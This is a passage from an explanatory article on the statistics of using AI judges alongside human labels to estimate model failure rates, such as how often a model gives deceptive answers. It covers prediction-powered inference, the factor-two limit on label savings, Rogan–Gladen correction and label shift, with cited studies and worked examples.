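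Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, repeated the exercise with AI judges and win rates. The human votes came from two public datasets, Chatbot Arena (about 33,000 votes on 20 models) and MT Bench (about 3,360 votes on six). The judges were GPT-4 and three reward models, smaller models trained to score answers by how much people would like them. The researchers turned each pair of scores into a probability that the first answer would win. They then computed ρ², the share of human labels saved, for every pair of models with at least 100 votes, and averaged the results.

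| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Fine-tuning the judge on existing human votes helped more than using a bigger judge. For each model under evaluation, Zhou and colleagues trained the judge only on votes about the other models, so the gains carried over to a model absent from its training data. After this training, a reward model with 2 billion parameters matched or nearly matched GPT-4.

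They also checked whether ρ² predicts the actual saving in human labels. They re-estimated each win rate 1,000 times from random subsets of the votes and plotted the error against the number of human labels. When they shrank the human-only curve horizontally by the predicted saving, it matched the control-variate curve. An evaluator can therefore label a small pilot sample, compute ρ², and use it to decide whether the judge is worth using. The running example's ρ² of 0.46 assumes a much better judge than these old ones. However, predicting which of two answers a person will prefer is also harder than spotting many kinds of misbehaviour.

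### The best use of a judge's label

So far the estimator has multiplied the judge's label by a constant. It would stay unbiased with any fixed function g of the label:

θ̂ = (average of g(Ŷ) over N) + (average of Y − g(Ŷ) over n).

The most precise choice is the function g that leaves the smallest errors Y − g(Ŷ). This is E[Y | Ŷ], the average human label among outputs with a given judge label. In the running example, 64% of the answers the judge flags and 2.3% of those it passes are deceptive, so the evaluator should count each flagged answer as 0.64 of a deception and each passed answer as 0.023.

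Chen and colleagues use this to order the methods. Plain prediction-powered inference assumes that E[Y | Ŷ] equals Ŷ, which treats every flag as a certain case of deception. PPI++ assumes that E[Y | Ŷ] is a straight line in Ŷ with slope λ. RePPI fits a flexible machine-learning model instead. If the fit is good enough, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with the same data in large samples.

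For yes-or-no labels, a straight line fits E[Y | Ŷ] exactly, because E[Y | Ŷ] has only two values and a line can pass through any two points. The line's slope is 0.64 − 0.023 = 0.617, which is the best λ when N is unlimited. Dividing by 1 + n/N lowers it to 0.60. The line's intercept doesn't matter, because a constant added to g cancels out of the estimator. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, PPI++ and the estimator based on E[Y | Ŷ] gave almost identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference.

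A straight line can fit poorly when the judge scores on a scale. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts outputs into categories 1, 2 and 3, while the true quality is a continuous number averaging 1, 2 and some higher value in the three categories. A line fits exactly when the third average is 3, and all the methods then do equally well, but it fits badly when that average is 9. In that case, with unlimited judge scores, the variance per human label would be 9 with the judge at full weight, 3 with the best line and 1 with a separate average for each category, compared with 13.7 for human labels alone. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage, so a poor fit only reduces precision.

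With real judges, even the best map may help little. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes each, and hid 90% of the votes. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, 90% intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide under plain prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 wide under PPI++. The standard formula gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 remaining human votes alone.

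### Probabilities instead of labels

A yes-or-no label discards how sure the judge was. Suppose the judge is confident in half of the running example's 2,500 flags, and 90% of those are right, compared with 38% of the rest. Overall, 64% of the flags are still right, but treating the two groups separately explains 56% of the variance in the human labels instead of 46%. The evaluator's 500 human labels would then give an estimate as precise as about 1,090 human labels would alone, up from 910.

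In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) measured the effect on news sentences, hate speech and reports of protests. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to state a probability for each category, and took the most likely category as the hard label, so the probabilities and the hard labels came from the same output. They then estimated regression coefficients, such as the difference in the rate of hate speech between platforms, and corrected them with a few hundred human labels.

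With the judge's output at full weight, using its probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. With a correction model learned from the human labels, the reduction was 0.57% to 4.08%. The reduction was probably larger at full weight because a probability such as 0.7 already acts as a reduced weight. A learned correction already adjusts the weight, so it benefits only from the extra information in the probabilities. On the hate-speech and protest data, hard labels at full weight gave larger errors than the human labels alone for all three models, and the learned correction removed this problem.

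At the small labelling budgets Wang and Li compared, using the judge's probabilities instead of its hard labels reduced the number of human judgments needed by 5.7% to 11.9% on news sentences and 6.8% to 11.1% on protests. For hate speech, the reduction ranged from about zero to 5.7%, depending on the model. The probabilities don't need to be accurate, since the human labels correct them, but they must contain information that the hard label lacks. When Wang and Li simulated probabilities that only recoded the hard label, the learned correction gave identical results with both. Without human correction, probabilities beat hard labels in only five of nine comparisons.

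### Several judges

An evaluator can also use several judges and give each its own weight. The same formula applies, with the covariance matrix of the judges' labels in place of Var(Ŷ) and the vector of their covariances with the human label in place of Cov(Y, Ŷ). The share of the human label's variance explained by the best weighted sum replaces ρ². If two judges each have correlation ρ with the human label, that share is 2ρ²/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two judges' labels.

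Suppose the evaluator adds a second judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. If the two make their mistakes independently, r is 0.46, the explained share rises from 0.46 to 0.63, and her 500 human labels are worth about 1,310. If r is 0.8, the share is only 0.51 and the labels are worth about 1,000. If the two always agree, the second judge adds nothing. (A weighted sum is no longer guaranteed to be the best map here, because two yes-or-no judges produce four combinations of labels.)

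Real judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. At that correlation, k judges are worth k/(1 + 0.391(k − 1)) independent ones. Nine are worth 2.18, and adding more can never raise the figure above 2.56.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, a test of whether judges pick the better of two answers. This was close to the 0.40 among Gemini models. Mixing leading models with open-weight ones worked better. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones, and adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. On a dataset of safety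 preferences, the figure rose from 1.96 to 3.11.

Fitted weights make better use of such a panel than a majority vote, which counts every judge equally, but estimating them requires human labels. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) tested ten automatic metrics as control variates for expert ratings of translations. For English to German, a single metric reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.158, and fitted weights for all ten reduced it to 0.160. For Chinese to English, all ten did slightly better than one, with an average error of 0.254 against 0.260.

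The best choice of judge also depends on price. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which judges to run, on how many outputs, and with what weights, to minimise the variance within a budget. One test estimated a Chatbot Arena win rate from 250 human labels, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Among the simpler methods, Flash alone was best on a small budget and both judges together were best on a large one. Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost more and its correlation with the human votes was no higher. The paper's method beat all of these at every budget.

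They also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before it judged mathematical solutions. Longer reasoning raised its correlation with the true labels but did not generally reduce its bias, which the human labels corrected anyway. In a third test, on the accuracy of biographies, coverage fell about one percentage point short of its target on large budgets, but not when they used 1,000 labelled examples instead of 250. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice separately for each output, running the expensive judge only where the expected gain in precision justifies its price.

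## How many human labels a judge can save

Better judges, probability scores and fitted weights all save human labels by raising ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more reliable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

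### The sample efficiency factor

The sample efficiency factor τ is the number of times more human labels an evaluator would need to get the same variance without the judge:

τ = (variance of the human-only estimate) / (variance of the estimate that uses the judge).

At the best judge weight, the previous section's variance formula gives

τ ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²),

and unlimited judge labels would reach this bound. In the running example ρ² is 0.46, so the bound is 1.86. With 20,000 judge labels the factor is 1.82, which is why 500 human labels were worth about 910. Large savings need a very high correlation. A factor of 5 requires a ρ² of 0.80, and a factor of 10 requires 0.90.

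For yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimator built from the same labels has lower variance than the weighted one. Dorner and colleagues show this using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. Chaganty and colleagues had proved it only for the worst case.

The same relationship tells an evaluator how many human labels to plan for. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n\*, the number of labels that a human-only study would need. If the judge scores M outputs in total, including those that humans also label, solving Kim's variance equation for n gives

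n = n\*(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²n\*/M).

For n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70, the evaluator needs 65 human labels if the judge scores 2,000 outputs. The minimum is n\*(1 − ρ²), or 60, however many outputs the judge scores. If the judge is weak, extra judge labels save almost no human labels. At n\* = 100 and ρ² = 0.10, going from 200 judge labels to 400 saves three. The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and she will collect too few human labels if the estimate is too high. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

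### The factor-two theorem

The model's score is the share of its outputs that humans accept, which is 1 − θ, or 90% in the running example. The theorem applies when the judge's rate of agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, which means the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model misbehaves. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half and τ is at most 2.

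Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its outputs and the judge errs on 1%. The judge is most useful if all its errors are false alarms. It catches every bad output and wrongly flags an equal number of good ones, so it flags 2% of outputs. The outputs it passes are all good, so their human labels have no variance. Half of the flagged outputs are bad, so their labels have variance 0.25. Averaged over all outputs, the remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Without the judge it is 0.0099, so τ is 0.0099 / 0.005 = 1.98. If half the errors are misses instead, τ falls to 1.32. If all of them are misses, the judge flags nothing and τ is 1.

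The general proof starts from the best use of a judge's label, which is to replace it with r, the chance that a human would call such an output bad. The variance left in the human label is r(1 − r), averaged over outputs. Now imagine guessing each human label with a random draw that comes up "bad" with probability r. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so the remaining variance is half the error rate of these guesses. Dorner and colleagues show that under the theorem's condition this error rate is at least θ. The remaining variance is therefore at least θ/2, against θ(1 − θ) without the judge, and so

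τ ≤ 2(1 − θ).

The limit is twice the model's score, so it is 1.4 for a model that scores 70%, 1.8 for one that scores 90%, and close to 2 only for a nearly perfect model.

The same argument applies to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model has failures, with ε at most 1, then τ is at most 2/ε. To save nine in ten human labels, the judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model has failures.

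The factor-two theorem doesn't cover the running example's judge, because the judge agrees with humans on 93.5% of answers, which is higher than the model's score of 90%. The judge's ε is 0.065/0.10 = 0.65, which allows a factor of up to 3.1. The actual factor is 1.86, which is below two because of this judge's mix of misses and false alarms.

### What the theorem assumes

The limit requires that the human and judge labels are both yes or no, that both samples are random, and that the estimator uses only the labels, not the text of the prompts and answers. For judges that score on a scale, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for the weighted estimator, not for every unbiased one.

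The estimator must also be unbiased, and a biased one can be more accurate. In the running example, the uncorrected judge score was as accurate as 143 human labels. An evaluator with only 30 human labels would get a smaller average error from that raw score than from any unbiased estimate, but she would have too few labels to know this.

The theorem matters most when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. On a question with two possible answers, a judge grades as accurately as it answers, so any judge that is worse than the model at answering meets the theorem's condition. The link is looser for alignment, because spotting a lie is a different skill from being honest, and a weaker model may be good at it. But the condition only compares the judge's error rate with the model's, and well-behaved models seldom fail. If a model lies in one answer out of 200, the factor-of-two limit applies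 to every judge that errs more often than that, however capable it is. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

### Agreement is the wrong statistic

Developers often justify an AI judge by its agreement with humans, and then, as Kim describes, drop the human labels and rely on the judge alone. But high agreement does not guarantee that the judge saves any human labels. Suppose 1% of answers are deceptive and a judge flags a random 1%. It agrees with humans on 98% of answers, and on average it flags the right share, but its correlation with the human labels is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. The evaluator doesn't know that the judge is unbiased. She would have to estimate its bias from her human labels, which is as hard as estimating the rate of deception directly.

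Judges that agree with humans equally often can also differ widely in how many human labels they save. The judges below all agree with humans on 93.5% of answers when the true rate is 10%.

| Judge's errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | Largest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.28 |
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| All misses | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.48 |

Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. Dorner and colleagues show that for any judge better than chance, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J, where J is Youden's J. In the running example, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.75. This range is wide, but in their experiments ρ² was usually much nearer the lower bound. They also show that ρ² never exceeds the smaller of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that misses half of all deceptive answers can therefore at most double the value of the human labels,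 even if it never raises a false alarm.

Agreement is an equally poor guide to rankings. A judge with 93.5% agreement can be biased by up to 6.5 points in either direction, and the direction can differ between models. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 13 points apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B in place of the answer key. Llama was 79% accurate, but using its answers badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. They also simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. This judge left the ranking almost intact, because its mistakes did not depend on which model it was marking.

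The worst mistakes are those the judge shares with the model. Suppose each question has two options, and the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge picks the same wrong option and marks the answer correct. The only answers it marks wrong are correct ones. In this case τ is at most 1.125.

### Savings on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor for the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, it was below two, often far below, except when flagship models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even for some judges that were better than the model they judged, such as GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the strongest model in the comparison gave a factor below two even when it judged the weakest.

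On MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 came close to two for some models but never reached it. A simple formula accounts for this. When each side wins about half the comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, sensitivity and specificity both equal the agreement rate a, and

ρ² = (2a − 1)².

| Agreement on balanced pairs | ρ² | Largest possible τ | Human labels needed to match 500 |
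|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 480 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.19 | 420 |
| 77% | 0.29 | 1.41 | 354 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 255 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 | 180 |

GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench experts about 85% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that the same judge saved only 12% of human labels on the same benchmark, a factor of about 1.14. Part of the difference from Dorner and colleagues' result probably comes from how the human labels were processed. Dorner and colleagues took the experts' majority vote and dropped all ties, which removes many of the hardest comparisons.

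*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of the top four results for an online shopping query are relevant. Human labels for 30 queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, which made the 30 labeled queries worth about 48, or (4.45/3.50)² ≈ 1.6 times as many. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, the standard error was 3.86 and the multiplier was 1.3.

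The Sonnet judgments cost $946, or about $50 for each human label they saved. Most of that spending was unnecessary, because Divekar found that 3,000 queries, which would have cost about $47 at the same price per query, gave almost the same standard error as 60,000. Gains in precision levelled off at roughly 100 judge labels per human label.

The paper is from 2026, but it uses judges from 2024. Newer judges do not always save more human labels. GPT-5.2 saved none in Chen and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena votes. Kim's planning figures don't show whether newer judges save more, because they are based on assumed values of ρ², not measurements of real judges.

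### Judging safety research

Current models do badly at some kinds of judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%.

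The formula for balanced pairs applies because the order of the two proposals in a pair is arbitrary and Baig and colleagues averaged each model's verdict over both orders. At 60% agreement, ρ² is 0.04, and 500 human comparisons plus unlimited judge labels would be worth about 520 human comparisons. A second human expert used as the judge would agree 77% of the time and increase the effective number of human comparisons by a factor of only 1.41.

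With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to savings factors from 1.00 to 1.19. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Picking the best of 19 models also inflates the top score. The benchmark keeps only the clearest comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs before the discussions, so a judge would probably save even less on an unfiltered set.

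Models may do better than this with more help. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. In a separate test, Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of researchers' preferences along with the scoring guide. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 got worse. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* reasonably objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. But even 66% agreement would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of only 1.11, and halving it would require more than 85% agreement.

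### Ways around the bound

The most direct way to reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of two is to use a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. This is realistic when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the developer is evaluating a weak model chosen because it is cheap. The MMLU results suggest that the gap has to be large, since a judge with a modest lead over the model did not pass a factor of two.

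Another way is to train a specialised judge on human labels. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested how well models predict scientists' preferences between research hypotheses. The best general-purpose reward model agreed with the scientists 49% to 55% of the time, which is about chance. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on biologists' preferences reached 69% on novelty, 67% on how likely a hypothesis was to be true, and 62% on feasibility, all higher than the agreement between human reviewers. But if the pairs are balanced, even 69% agreement multiplies the value of the human labels by only 1.17. Zhou and colleagues' best fine-tuned judge did somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, where it saved 24.8% of the labels, a factor of 1.33. Training clearly helps, but neither judge came close to doubling the value of the human labels.

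Replacing the judge's answers with probabilities also helps a little. Dorner and colleagues did this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the evaluated model's answer. The factor rose for every model and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker.

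Stratification means dividing the outputs into groups and estimating each group separately. A judge that is worse overall than the model it evaluates might be better on some topics, and the theorem would not apply to those topics. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, most subjects had a higher factor than the test as a whole, but none reached two. When the roles were reversed, the factor passed two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

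With groups, the evaluator can also collect more human labels where the judge is weakest. Kim calculates that this reduces the human labels needed by up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but by barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Large differences between groups may be common. Kim cites a 2026 study of empathic communication that measured agreement between experts and AI judges on 21 aspects of the same conversations. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

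## Correcting from the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error, which changes whenever the true failure rate changes. An older correction, which epidemiologists use for disease screening, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. These can stay the same when the true rate changes, so an evaluator can use human labels from a sample with a different failure rate. But when the labelled sample is a random draw from the target distribution, the older correction gives wider intervals than prediction-powered inference, and often wider than the human labels alone.

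### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The share of outputs the judge flags, p, is a straight line in the true rate:

p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)θ.

The evaluator can measure p accurately from 20,000 judge labels. If she also knows q0 and q1, the only unknown is θ. Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

In the running example this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.075/0.75 = 0.10. The subtraction removes the 5% of answers that the judge would flag even if the model never deceived anyone. We divide by 0.75 because each extra percentage point of deception raises the flag rate by only 0.75 points.

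The denominator is Youden's J, the judge's flag rate on deceptive answers (80%) minus its flag rate on honest ones (5%). If the judge flags both kinds equally often, the formula divides by zero.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

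### Why a weak judge makes the estimate noisy

Dividing by J also magnifies every sampling error in the numerator. The standard error therefore grows as 1/J and the variance as 1/J². Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, in this notation, is

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/n1] / J²,

where n0 and n1 are the numbers of labelled answers that humans call honest and deceptive. The three terms are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the running example n0 is about 450 and n1 about 50. The standard error is 0.0148 and the 95% interval is ±0.029, wider than the ±0.026 from the 500 human labels alone. The specificity accounts for 70% of the variance.

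| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | J | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, full weight | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.99 | 0.94 | ±0.012 | ±0.011 | ±0.011 |
| 0.80, 0.95 | 0.75 | ±0.029 | ±0.023 | ±0.0195 |
| 0.70, 0.90 | 0.60 | ±0.047 | ±0.030 | ±0.023 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | ±0.22 | ±0.048 | ±0.026 |

A common mistake is to treat the sensitivity and specificity as known. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticised COVID-19 surveys for this, since the accuracy of a test is an estimate. In the running example, leaving out the last two terms of the variance would shrink the interval to ±0.006, and it would contain the true rate only about 32% of the time.

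The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge's flag rate is below its estimated false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to AI recommendations of items that may not exist in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

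The usual fix is to set such estimates to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study where GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. The study computes its confidence intervals by redrawing the judge's error rates and the reviewed papers 10,000 times, which accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing. The paper points out that no correction can recover the true rate from such a judge.

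### An interval for AI judges

Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval on the variance formula above, with an adjustment for small samples that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. They add one correct and one incorrect judgment to the counts used to estimate each error rate, shift the centre slightly, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. If the judge misses 10 of the 50 deceptive answers in the labelled sample and flags 22 of the 450 honest ones, the interval runs from 7.3% to 13.2%.

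They simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 judge-only outputs and 200 labelled ones. At each of 21 true rates, the interval's coverage over 10,000 repetitions was close to 95%. They then tested the interval on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six models, they used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to check the corrected win rate. Over 100 random splits, coverage ranged from 95% to 99%, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

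Because the formula needs only the two error rates, the evaluator can choose how many deceptive and how many honest answers to include in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the shortest interval when the judge is accurate:

n0/n1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

They suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. For the running example, the ratio is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, or about 389 honest and 111 deceptive answers. That gives ±0.0285, compared with ±0.034 for an equal split. A random draw already gives ±0.029, so the rule mainly helps avoid a bad split. It is also hard to apply without existing labels, because nobody knows which answers are deceptive until humans have read them. The rule is more useful for drawing from an existing pool of human labels.

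Correcting each model's score does not always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked the six models with and without the correction and counted how often each ranking exactly matched the human one.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

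GPT-4.1's raw scores already put the models in nearly the right order, so with few human labels the correction mostly added noise. Correction can also make the estimate of a single rate less accurate. In the running example, the corrected estimate has a larger mean squared error than the judge's raw score with fewer than about 170 human labels.

### Comparison with prediction-powered inference

When the error rates come from the labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be rewritten as

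θ̂ = (average of Y over n) + (1/J) × (average of Ŷ over N − average of Ŷ over n),

with J estimated from the same sample. This is the control-variate estimator with a judge weight of 1/J, a link that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives for labelled data from a different model. In the running example the weight is 1.33. The best weight is 0.60, and any weight above 1.2 does worse than the human labels alone. The correction trusts the judge too much, and a worse judge gets a larger weight.

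Chen and colleagues prove that plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided that both sets come from the same distribution and the judge is better than chance but not perfect. The two methods give the judge different weights, and the variance is a parabola in that weight, with its lowest point at or below 1. Plain prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1. Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is greater than 1 and therefore gives a higher variance.

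With unlimited judge labels, the variances relative to the human labels alone are

- 1 − ρ² for prediction-powered inference at its best weight, and
- 1/ρ² − 1 for Rogan–Gladen.

The second is 1/ρ² times the first. In the running example, where ρ² is 0.46, Rogan–Gladen needs 2.2 times as many human labels for the same precision. It is more precise than the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues' condition for preferring the judge, which they write in terms of q0, q1 and θ, reduces to the same requirement in large samples. Dorner and colleagues' factor-two theorem implies that ρ² is at most one half when the judge errs at least as often as the model misbehaves, so on a random sample such a judge can never make Rogan–Gladen more precise than human labels alone.

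This helps explain why none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation. The judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared Alpaca-13B with other models. Opus 4.6 came close, but for evenly balanced comparisons a judge would have to agree with humans more than 85% of the time. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

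In Chen and colleagues' simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. In their Chatbot Arena test, 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, roughly three times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered so much of the range from 0 to 1 that they gave almost no information about which model was better.

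With a random labelled sample, there is no statistical reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen.

### When the true rate changes

Labelled samples are often not random draws. Deceptive answers are rare, so a team that wants to study a judge's mistakes may include extra deceptive answers in its sample. Suppose the 500 labelled answers have a failure rate of 30%, while the target still has 10%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, this difference is called label shift.

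The judge flags 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5% of the labelled sample and 12.5% of the target. Humans find 30% of the labelled sample deceptive, so the rectifier is 0.30 − 0.275 = +0.025. On a random sample of the target it would have been −0.025, so the correction has the wrong sign. This happens because the judge misses more answers than it wrongly flags when the failure rate is 30%, but wrongly flags more than it misses when the rate is 10%.

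Plain prediction-powered inference estimates the rate as 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15, with an interval of ±0.027. Such an interval would contain the true rate of 0.10 only about one time in twenty.

Reducing the judge's weight makes the bias worse. An evaluator who computes the best weight from the labelled sample gets 0.77, and the estimate becomes 0.30 + 0.77 × (0.125 − 0.275) ≈ 0.18. PPI++ as published computes the variance of the judge's labels from all the outputs, which here raises the weight to 1.37 and gives an estimate of 0.094. That estimate is close to the truth only by luck, since the same procedure would return about 0.02 if 50% of the labelled outputs were failures.

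Rogan–Gladen uses only the sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, not its failure rate, so the estimate is still (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.10. With 150 deceptive and 350 honest answers in that sample, the interval is again ±0.029.

A single formula covers these results. Write θL for the failure rate in the labelled sample. An estimate with a fixed judge weight λ has bias

(θL − θ)(1 − λJ).

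The bias is the full 20 points at λ = 0, where the evaluator ignores the judge, and 5 points at λ = 1. It disappears at λ = 1/J, whatever the two failure rates are. Fiedler derives this as the only weight that removes the bias when the labelled data have a different true failure rate. It is therefore different from the weight that minimises noise on a random sample, and the evaluator has to decide whether her problem is label shift or noise.

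Simulation results are consistent with the algebra. Lee and colleagues fixed the target rate at 50% and varied the labelled sample's rate from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which learns how judge scores map to human labels. Rogan–Gladen's average absolute bias stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by 0.14 in either direction at the largest shifts. This is useful evidence because the paper's own method did worse. Without a shift, Rogan–Gladen was much less efficient, as Chen and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

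Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced prediction-powered inference, also gave a separate procedure for label shift. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label to outputs of each true type. With two labels, the matrix contains only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements.

The same approach works for judges that sort outputs into several categories. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge put 312 papers in the "weak accept" category when the true number was 250, and the correction brought the average estimate down to 265. More categories require more human labels, since the evaluator has to estimate the judge's errors in each one. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) develops confidence regions that account for small samples. It treats the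 matrix equations as constraints on the possible answers instead of inverting the estimated matrix of the judge's error rates, which can magnify errors in that matrix.

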